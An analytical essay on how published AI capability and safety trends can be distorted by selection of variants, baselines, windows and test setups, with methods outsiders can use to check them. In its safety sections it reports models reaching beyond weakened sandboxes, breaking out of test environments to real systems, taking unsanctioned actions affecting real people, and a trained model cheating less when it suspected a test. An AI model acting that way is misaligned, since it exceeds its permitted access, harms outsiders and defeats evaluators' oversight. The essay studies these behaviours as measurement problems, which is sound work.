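In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the variants differ in true ability, so the winner is partly lucky and partly better, while Arena's variants are identical, so its simulation measures only luck. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so a gain of 11 points at 3,000 votes would be about 19 points at 1,000. The intervals around the two identical copies imply a standard deviation of about 11 points each, which would give the best of 27 a lucky gain of about 22. Luck therefore probably adds about 10 to 20 points, which is enough to move a model past several rivals but far less than 100.

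Arena argues that benchmarks are meant to find truly better variants. This is fair if the company then releases the variant it tested. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A variant can also please Arena's voters more without being better at anything else.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a score based on votes from before release is preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. A company that offers a model early on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Fresh votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck, but if Arena pools them with the old ones, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones still leaves 60% of that part. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results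 privately. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants they tested, so readers can't tell whether the number is growing.

### One model, two scores

Differences in setup can change scores by much more than these gains. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a player must work out by playing. ARC Prize, the non-profit that created it, tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI's models keep the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarize long histories.

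ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores for the September 2026 model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100%, but Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% on the standard setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | – |
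| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports of the September launch compared 99.9% with 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. On the standard setup, the gain was 55 points. TNW, which had made the same comparison, still calls the smaller gain enormous. From September to November, the adapted scores understate the progress. The standard score rose by almost 8 points, but the adapted score was already at its ceiling and could barely rise. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78%, 99.95% and 100% in a single column, so a plot of that column shows a huge jump followed by almost no change.

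The table has no score for the older model with the adapted setup, which would have raised that model's score too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its reasoning and summarize its history. The standard setup at the time discarded the reasoning and the oldest moves.

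That change reversed a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, far above Sol's official 7.8% but below Sol's 38.3% with the change. The comparison also mixes public games with ones that ARC Prize keeps private. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that it is fair to use general settings open to all customers, but not software built for this particular test. He accepted that companies may use different settings if they clearly report them along with the cost.

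The standard setup compares models under equal conditions, and the adapted one is closer to what customers use. A trend can use either, but it should use the same one throughout or include a model tested on both where it switches.

A benchmark snapshot also depends on how many attempts it was chosen from. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the best score on the adapted setup was 99.9%. The other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%, with the highest effort level scoring 98.6%. On the standard setup, the model scored 17.5% at low effort but 35.2% with reasoning switched off. It is hard to tell whether this is luck, because each published score comes from a single run. ARC Prize published the results for all six levels, so readers can see the other scores behind the headline number.

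A benchmark score can depend on the date someone copied it. Fortune magazine found, according to TNW, that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. An evaluation specialist quoted in the article said that such details often keep changing until the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should explain their revisions. Tests also change. METR revised its task suite, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced its index the day after its first results for GPT-6 Astra.

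### A test that found no significant selection

If developers often tuned their models to particular benchmarks, or published only flattering results, models should look better on the benchmarks that developers report than on the ones they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, tested this prediction. (Google DeepMind funded the work.)

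They counted a benchmark as "optimized for" if any of eight large developers, including Google DeepMind, had ever published a score on it. To keep the reported and unreported benchmarks similar in difficulty, they used only those from 2024 or later, which left nine reported and ten unreported. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group, using one shared benchmark to put both estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

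On average, models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the paper's estimated pace of 0.55 units a year. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap between the groups. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the shared benchmark, averaging 0.22.

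This is good evidence that gaming doesn't explain most of the progress on benchmarks. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Judging roughly from the average p-value, the gap would have been statistically significant only if it had reached 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress. An average over all models could also hide heavy selection by one company.

Because the test compares benchmarks, it can't detect a developer that publishes its good models' scores on a benchmark and withholds its weaker models' scores. It would also miss private testing that raises scores equally on both groups of benchmarks, because the gap would stay at zero. The test measures only the average gap, but a slope would be distorted by a gap that widened over time. The data also contain some selection, because Ho and colleagues took the highest score when a model had results from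 several evaluation settings. If newer models have more settings to choose from, that rule will slightly steepen the trend, as in the example of the growing N.

### Studies of outdated models

Academic studies often err in the opposite direction. By the time a study of "AI" in medicine or law appears, the models it tested may be far behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the tested models with the most capable public model at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 ECI points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

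The gap comes partly from the models' age and partly from researchers choosing smaller, cheaper models when a stronger one from the same family was available. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts still draw conclusions about AI in general. Among the reasoning-model papers they could check in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts give the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, who might also choose newer models, so the true median could lie between the two figures. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they could not measure how many conclusions a newer model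 would overturn.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap grows by about 4 points a year, whereas a constant lag would only delay the trend in published results. If the frontier rises by 13 points a year, roughly Anthropic's pace before October 2025, a trend line through the academic studies would rise by only 9. A reader who relied on those studies would underestimate the speed of progress by almost a third, even if every study reported its results correctly.

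## Can safety trends be manufactured in the same way?

Safety trends are easier to distort than capability trends. Dangerous behaviour is usually rare, so a failure rate is based on few events. The series are short because testers change their tests with almost every model. And the developer that reports a rate often chooses which earlier model to use for comparison.

Suppose two successive models are equally unsafe, each failing on 1% of prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts, each will fail about ten times, give or take three. About 8% of the time, the newer model's measured failure rate will be at most half the older one's by luck alone. A capability score near 50% on 1,000 questions has a chance error of only 1.6 points, so luck will practically never halve it.

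A developer can therefore show progress without rerunning a test until it is clean. If the developer has five earlier models, all as unsafe as the new one, the worst result among the five will average about 14 failures. Using that result as the baseline makes failures appear to fall by about a quarter.

### Which model is the baseline?

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. The rate for the new Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Two earlier models provide very different baselines:

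| Baseline | Its rate | Change to Mythos 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | Down 35.9 points, or 92% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Down 0.2 points, or 6% |

Pogorelec's headline presents the result as an improvement without naming a baseline, and so does Kovacs's (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

Both comparisons are correct. Mythos 5 is a natural baseline because it belongs to the same model family, and a customer who moves from it to Mythos 5.2 gets a much lower rate. But Anthropic had already reached that low rate in September with Opus 5.5, and there may have been no improvement since. A gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant only with about 60,000 scenarios per model, whereas about 20 would be enough to detect the drop from 39%. The rate for Mythos 5.1, released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, would help show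 when the larger models improved.

Even if the 92% fall in the rate is real, the number of incidents may not fall. The rate fell by a factor of 12.6, so if rates in ordinary use fell as much, the number of incidents would return to its old level once agents did 12.6 times as much work.

Anthropic itself sometimes gives two baselines. Fable 5.1 is the version of Mythos 5.1 for general use, with stronger safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A reader who saw only one of these comparisons could have concluded that the safeguards were unusually lenient or unusually strict.

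A change in a rate can also be ambiguous, whatever the baseline. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. This could mean that it blocked fewer harmless requests by mistake or that its protection was weaker. Anthropic says that the protection is as strong as before, but checking this requires the share of harmful requests that get through.

### What counts as a failure?

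The sandbox rates above count how often a model uses something outside the sandbox, but an evaluator could instead count every time it reaches outside. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which an agent gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. An evaluator could therefore report a common problem by counting every time a model reaches outside, or a large improvement by counting only the misaligned behavior that follows.

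A test's instructions can also affect the measured rate. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced the rate at which models reached outside it by up to 96%. At the largest reduction, the rate was 25 times as high without the measures. If a later version of a test includes such a description and the earlier one did not, the rate can fall sharply without any change in the model.

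Anthropic now runs Siren before it releases a model to help decide which behaviours to address. This is a sensible use of a test, but it makes the test a worse measure of the overall trend. Developers will tend to fix what the test detects, so rates of those behaviours may fall faster on Siren than in situations it doesn't cover.

Testers may also have good reasons to change a setup. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default. A later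 model tested without a connection could hardly affect outsiders, so a fall from nine such runs to none would show little about the model.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. A falling failure rate then has two explanations: the model has become safer, or it has become better at recognizing tests. If a is the share of cases in which it suspects a test,

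measured rate = (1 − a) × rate without suspicion + a × rate with suspicion

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect how it behaves, as an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), summarizes the experiment. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating. In its reasoning, it often said that not cheating was the desired behaviour in such a test. Before the training, the same framing made no significant difference. The trained model is an artificial extreme, but it shows that a model with a low rate of misbehaviour in a test can still have a strong tendency to misbehave elsewhere.

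cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures for ordinary Claude models. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether the model treats an audit as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice. This happened in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

These shares are enough to reverse the comparison between the two newest models. Suppose the same shares apply in the weakened sandbox, and that a model never uses anything outside it when it suspects a test. The rate without suspicion is then 3.3/0.64 = 5.2% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1/0.57 = 5.4% for Mythos 5.2, so the slight fall from 3.3% to 3.1% becomes a slight rise.

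The same arithmetic makes it hard to attribute the whole drop from 39% to test awareness. Even if suspecting a test always prevented the behaviour, the share of cases in which the model was suspicious would have to rise from, for example, 32% to about 95%. The audit figures are far below that. But in another AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider that possibility without acting on it, so most of the drop is probably real, though test awareness may have contributed.

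cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. Comparing the transcripts with and without suspicion would not settle this, because models may become suspicious mainly in the most contrived or tempting scenarios. A better method is to present the same task in different ways, as in the experiment with the trained cheater.

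Suspicion might even make behaviour worse, because a model that treats its environment as a simulation may take actions it would otherwise avoid. In four earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had connected the models to the open internet.

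### Two points are not a trend

AISI has also reported that the expert time needed to defeat safeguards rose sharply between two models. This is good news about the later model, but weak evidence that safeguards are improving in general. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so there is no scatter from which to estimate the noise.

Such times probably vary a lot, because an expert may find a weakness early or late. As an invented example, suppose they typically vary by a factor of three, and experts need one hour for the first model and eight for the second. If both sets of safeguards were equally strong, chance alone would produce a rise of at least eightfold about 9% of the time. It would be reckless to extend a trend line from these two results. If the models came out six months apart, the line would predict 64 hours for a model released six months after the second, and 512 hours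 for one released a year after it.

A tester who has measured five models can also choose among ten pairs and report the one with the largest increase. If the two models come from different companies, the difference may reflect how much each company invests in safeguards rather than how safeguards have changed over time. If testers limit expert time to a fixed number of hours, they learn only that the strongest safeguards would have taken longer. Leaving those cases out of the average understates the progress.

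AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 shows how uncertain each point in a safety trend can be. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35% if the runs are independent. If AISI repeated the exercise under the same conditions with a newer model and saw such actions in four of 43 runs, the rate would fall by more than half, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.5). It would be significant only if the newer model took unsanctioned actions in two runs or fewer.

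### Counts depend on how hard people look

Counts of real events avoid some of the problems of artificial tests, but they depend on how many events people find. The technology site Clubic reported that over 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

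A steady share sounds more reassuring than a doubled total, but if both hold, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from under 700 to about 1,400. These figures don't show whether software has become less secure, because AI tools find many flaws that were there all along. If attackers would never have used any of these older flaws, the exploited share should have fallen. But publishing a flaw can help attackers exploit it before users install the fix, so searching for flaws can itself increase the number exploited. The 2026 count of exploited flaws may still rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded in autumn.

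Trends in reported harm can also look reassuring. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents an Epoch AI analysis as new data on whether AI's growing cyber skills affect people's lives. The analysis found that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. A release date is a better starting point than a low month picked from the incident chart, because the reason for choosing it doesn't depend on the result. But there are many releases to choose from, and an analyst could just as reasonably have started from an earlier model, such as Mythos Preview, or waited for a freely downloadable model with similar skills.

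The window was also short, about four months from Fable 5's release in June to Stewart's newsletter in October. If there were 40 serious incidents in the four months before the release and 40 in the four months after, the 95% interval for the change would run from a 35% fall to a 55% rise. Victims often discover or disclose an attack late, which makes the latest months look quieter than they were. The flat count is some evidence against an explosion of attacks, but attacks could still have increased substantially.

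Anthropic's own incidents show the effect of searching most clearly. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began to search its old test records, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the count developed:

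| Search | Transcripts | Incidents known afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First search, published 30 July | About 141,000 | 3 |
| Records missed by the first search | – | 4 |
| Wider search, published 9 September | About 481 million | 4 |

The disclosure dates show when Anthropic looked for incidents, which it did because of OpenAI's announcement. The fourth incident had happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A chart by date of disclosure would show no incidents before late July and four by early September, which would look like a sudden decline in safety.

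The choice of denominator has an even larger effect. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower. The wider search added many transcripts in which an incident was much less likely, including some from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The smaller set gives a better estimate of the risk in cyber tests with internet access.

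Finding no further cases in 481 million transcripts is still useful evidence, if the search would have recognized them. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. It would have missed any incident that left no such signs. The first search had already missed one set of records, which Anthropic found only while assembling transcripts for METR.

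Trends in public databases also reflect press attention. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records news coverage of the company's August risk report. Counting this as a hazard may be reasonable, because the report discusses dangerous capabilities. But the number of such entries will rise when companies publish more risk reports or journalists cover them more closely, and a secretive company will look safer than an open one.

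A count can also be low because nobody was measuring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months. A chart of blocked requests would have shown zero for those conversations, however dangerous they were, because the filters were off. When a company closes such a gap, the number of blocked requests can rise even though its users are better protected.

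### "Not yet" a factor of two

A yes-or-no verdict can hide a trend when the number behind it is close to the threshold. For example, Anthropic's safety policy sets its early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts what METR found when it reviewed the private version. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

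The public wording was literally correct, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to the threshold. If the indicator had a standard error of 0.2, for example, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2. METR's own later estimate was also about 2. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but its objection concerned how close the company was to its own warning threshold.

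Verdicts also distort the timing of a change. Suppose three successive reports find speed-ups of 1.5, 1.97 and 2.03. Almost all of the increase came between the first and second reports, but readers who see only whether the company has crossed the threshold get "no", "no" and "yes", so they may think something changed suddenly just before the third.

A moving baseline can hide a change altogether. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". If the trend is getting steeper, each model can match the latest trend while the pace of research keeps rising. The policy avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, the pace of research before AI contributed much.

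The evidence behind successive verdicts has changed as well. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticized the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a researcher, as many as 17% of the staff could disagree, at 95% confidence. METR also objected to the survey's wording and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

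By August, Anthropic had another measure, CoBench, in which models look for the root causes of problems from the company's own history. Anthropic considers 85% the level at which a model could replace its research staff. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. The internal model leads Mythos Preview by 8 points and the newer Mythos 5 by 12.5.

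But Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which probably made later models look somewhat better by comparison. Suppose two equally good models each solve 70 of 100 tasks, including 55 that both solve. If the tester removes every task that the first model solves, the first model scores zero on the remaining 30 and the second scores 50%. Anthropic's filter was much milder, since Mythos Preview still solved more than half of the remaining tasks. Removing easy tasks also lowers every model's score, so the distance to 85% depends partly on the filter.

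Anthropic's overall ratings show how a trend can change after publication. In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and thezvi notes that it also retroactively changed its February rating to "low". The revision turned a rise in rated risk into a flat trend. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, not to a measured change in its models. The report covered the period up to 15 July, but its rating also took into account incidents that Anthropic disclosed two weeks later, whereas the Vioxx paper left out the late heart attacks.

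Outside reviews can be selective too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company checked the text, so a reader can take this review at face value. But if companies keep such a right, only the reviews they allow will be published, and a series of these could show growing approval even if reviewers had become more critical.

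## What can an outsider check in a published trend?

Anyone who has the dates and values behind a chart can find out how much the trend depends on its author's choices. The easiest check is to redraw the line with other start and end dates, and the next easiest is to leave out one model at a time. Both need only a spreadsheet. A specification curve takes more judgment, because the outsider has to decide which analyses are reasonable. Testing whether chance could explain the trend in a chosen window takes a short program. None of these checks can recover undisclosed runs or models.

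### Every start and end date

A window grid shows the slope for every admissible pair of start and end dates. A window is admissible if it contains enough points to give a usable slope and none that should be excluded for a good reason, such as time horizons above METR's 16-hour limit. The outsider marks the reported window on the grid and compares its slope with those of neighbouring windows.

The grid below uses seven models from METR's January revision, each with a longer time horizon than the one before. Each entry is the doubling time, in days, of a trend line fitted to at least four of these models.

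| First model | Up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to o3 | Up to GPT-5 | Up to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 176 | 144 | 133 | 131 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | – | 101 | 100 | 104 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | – | 81 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | – | – | – | 120 |

The seven models closely reproduce METR's own figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which came from a slightly longer list of models. The last column shows that growth up to Opus 4.5 looks fastest when measured from 2024. METR printed the slower figures next to the 89 days, but someone who quotes only the 89 days has selected the fastest rate in the column.

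The grid also shows that the doubling time depends more on where the window starts than on where it ends. Once a line includes GPT-5, extending it to Opus 4.5 changes the doubling time by about 10 days at most, while moving the start by one model changes it by up to 33 days.

In a long series, colours are easier to read than numbers. Risbey and colleagues drew a coloured grid of every global temperature trend of 3 to 25 years that ended between 1989 and 2016. Warming trends were red, cooling trends were blue, and a black dot marked each trend that differed significantly from zero. In NASA's record, it took up to 17 years of data to establish warming during the supposed pause in warming. The grid also showed an earlier period just like it, which nobody had named. A reader who sees only the reported window can't compare it with earlier periods.

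### Leaving out one model at a time

An outsider can check whether a trend depends on a single model by refitting the line with one point left out at a time, starting with the first and the last. A trend that does depend on a single model is fragile, even if there was a good reason for choosing its time window.

Across the five models from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubles every 90 days. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 or GPT-5 changes that doubling time by about a day at most. Leaving out Opus 4.5 shortens it to 81 days, and leaving out GPT-4o lengthens it to 120. The claim that horizons double every three months therefore depends on GPT-4o, whose estimated horizon METR had just cut by almost half.

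Dropping one model at a time can miss a problem that two models share. The line from March 2023 has a doubling time of 131 days. This becomes 104 days without the first version of GPT-4 and 137 without the second, but 90 without both, because each version kept the early end of the line high when only the other was dropped. It also helps to drop related models together, such as all versions of one model or all models from one company.

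Epoch AI did something similar when it compared eight growth curves. For each dataset, it removed each observation in turn, or each block covering 10% of a daily series, and checked whether a different curve predicted best. A curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. The same caution applies to leave-one-out results in general, which show what a trend depends on but not the probability that it is real.

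### All reasonable analyses at once

The grid varies only the dates. Authors also choose the models, the version of the test and the scale, and these choices can interact. A specification curve shows the results from every reasonable way of analysing the same data, so it covers all these choices together.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson introduced the method in *Specification Curve* (2015) by applying it to a disputed study that found hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They listed the choices behind the study, such as which storms to leave out as outliers and how to measure a name's femininity. Combining the reasonable options gave 1,728 analyses. They sorted the results by size and marked under each one which options had produced it.

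In most of the 1,728 analyses, as in the original study, feminine names were associated with more deaths, but only 37 of the results were statistically significant. The estimates ranged from 1 death fewer to 12 more. The journal had printed four critical letters, each based on its writers' preferred analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that it could have printed nearly 1,700 letters in which the effect isn't significant, and 37 replies in which it is.

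Steegen et al. (2016) proposed a similar method, multiverse analysis, which focuses on how researchers prepare their data. They re-examined a study reporting that fertility affected women's religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The raw data allowed 120 reasonable versions of the dataset, which differed, for example, in which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile. The effect was significant in 7 of them. Steegen et al. took most of the alternatives from the original researchers' other papers, to avoid inventing options those researchers would have rejected. An outsider checking an AI company's trend can likewise take alternative windows, baselines and model lists from the company's earlier reports.

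An outsider can build a small specification curve from METR's figures. Fitting the ten windows of the grid on both the old and the new task suite gives 20 doubling times for the same seven models. They range from 81 to 220 days, with a median of 132. All but one are shorter than 196 days, the doubling time since 2019, so the claim that growth since 2023 has been faster than the longer trend holds for almost every choice of window and suite. Only two are clearly below 100 days, and both use the new suite and start with GPT-4o, so the claim of "doubling every three months" depends on making both choices.

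Nguyen and Fithian compared four ways of turning successes and failures into time horizons. One, which gives every model's success curve the same steepness, predicted held-out results better than METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. Analysts also choose the shape of the trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a competing growth curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's first study. METR's exponential line already explained 98% of the variation in those models' horizons (on a log scale), so any other curve that fits as well must closely match it on the data so far, but their forecasts can still differ.

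Readers of a specification curve can mistake the most frequent result for the most probable one, which Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call an "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. Finding 19 of 20 doubling times below 196 days does not make the claim 95% certain, because the 20 lines share the same seven models. If GPT-4o's horizon is wrong, most of the lines are wrong too.

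Rohrer and colleagues also ask whether all the analyses address the same question. If AI progress sped up in 2024, a trend line starting in 2023 and one starting in 2025 measure different things, and part of the difference between them reflects the speed-up rather than uncertainty. An outsider should therefore use separate curves for separate claims, such as the growth rate since 2023 and the growth rate now.

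### Testing a window against chance

Some window in a grid has to be the steepest. If the reported window is that one, an outsider needs to know how steep the steepest window would be if the underlying trend had not changed. The outsider can estimate this by simulation, much as Rahmstorf and colleagues did for global warming.

Take the earlier invented developer, with a new model every three months and time horizons that double every six. If one point on the scale is half a doubling, the trend is one point per model. Suppose its 24 models score

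1, 1, 4, 7, 5, 5, 4, 8, 10, 9, 11, 12, 16, 15, 14, 16, 16, 18, 17, 18, 20, 23, 24, 26.

After the last release, someone reports that progress has nearly doubled, because the latest six models gained 1.89 points each, a doubling every 3.2 months. The test goes as follows:

1. List the windows that the author could have reported. Here these are the 19 runs of six consecutive models.
2. Fit one line to the whole series. It rises by exactly 1 point per model, with a scatter of 1.51 points.
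3. For each window, subtract the long-run slope from the window's slope and divide by the standard error. By the formula for the error of a slope, that is 0.239 × 1.51 = 0.36 for six models. The reported window gives (1.89 − 1)/0.36 = 2.46, and no other window is as far from zero in either direction.
4. Create an artificial series with a constant trend by adding a residual, drawn at random from the 24 real ones, to each point on the long-run line. Fitting a line makes residuals slightly too small, so multiply them by √(24/22), an increase of about 4%.
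5. Find the largest departure among the 19 windows of the artificial series, up or down, using the same standard error of 0.36.
6. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the largest departure is at least 2.46.

The naive p-value, which treats the latest six models as the only window anyone could have reported, is 1.4%. The corrected p-value is roughly 20%, because about one in five of the artificial steady series contains a six-model window with a departure at least as large. About half contain a window beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold for the largest departure among the 19 windows would have to be about 3.

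Even 20% is too low, because it takes the window length of six models as given. If longer windows are allowed, the same 24 scores also contain a slowdown. From the 13th to the 20th model, they rise by only 0.43 points per model, a doubling every 14 months. This differs from the long-run trend by 2.46 standard errors, as much as the acceleration does. An author could have announced the slowdown after the 20th model and the acceleration after the 24th, each with a naive p-value of 1.4%, although the series fits a steady trend throughout.

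Step 3 matters more if the eligible windows differ in length. Comparing raw slopes would almost always single out the shortest windows, which are the noisiest. Dividing each slope by its standard error makes windows of different lengths comparable.

An outsider can use the same simulation to test a whole specification curve. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. For an AI series, shuffling release dates would remove the trend itself, so the outsider instead reruns every analysis on the artificial series with a constant trend.

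### Forecast tests that allow for the search

Economists face a similar problem when they test forecasting methods. They usually fit a method to the early part of a series and check how well it predicts the rest. The result can depend on how many methods they tried, how much data each one used, and where they divided the series, so they have developed tests that account for such choices.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares the problem of trying many methods to a newsletter fraud. The sender tells half of a large group that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who got the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 1,600 people, 100 will have seen four correct predictions in a row after four weeks, and some may be willing to pay for the fifth.

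White's test starts from the hypothesis that none of the methods tried is better than a simple benchmark. It measures how far the best method beats the benchmark, then resamples the data many times to estimate how large that lead could be by luck alone. The p-value is the share of resamples in which luck produces at least the observed lead. In Epoch AI's comparison, the benchmark would be the single straight line, and the test would check whether the best of the seven rival curves beats it by more than luck would explain if none of the seven were actually better.

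The test requires the prediction errors of every method tried, including methods other researchers tried if their failures influenced the choice. An outsider seldom has these errors. White also assumes that the methods' relative performance is stable over time, though neighbouring observations may depend on each other. The resampling preserves that dependence by drawing blocks of consecutive observations, with random lengths, instead of single observations.

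Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect of trying every dividing date between 10% and 90% of the series and reporting the best result. For a method with one more parameter than its benchmark, a test at the 5% level then falsely detects predictive power 15% of the time. More extra parameters raise this false-positive rate. Searching only between 80% and 90% still gives a rate above 10%, because false positives tend to appear when little data remains for the evaluation. Real predictive power is more likely to show up with an early split, which leaves a longer evaluation period.

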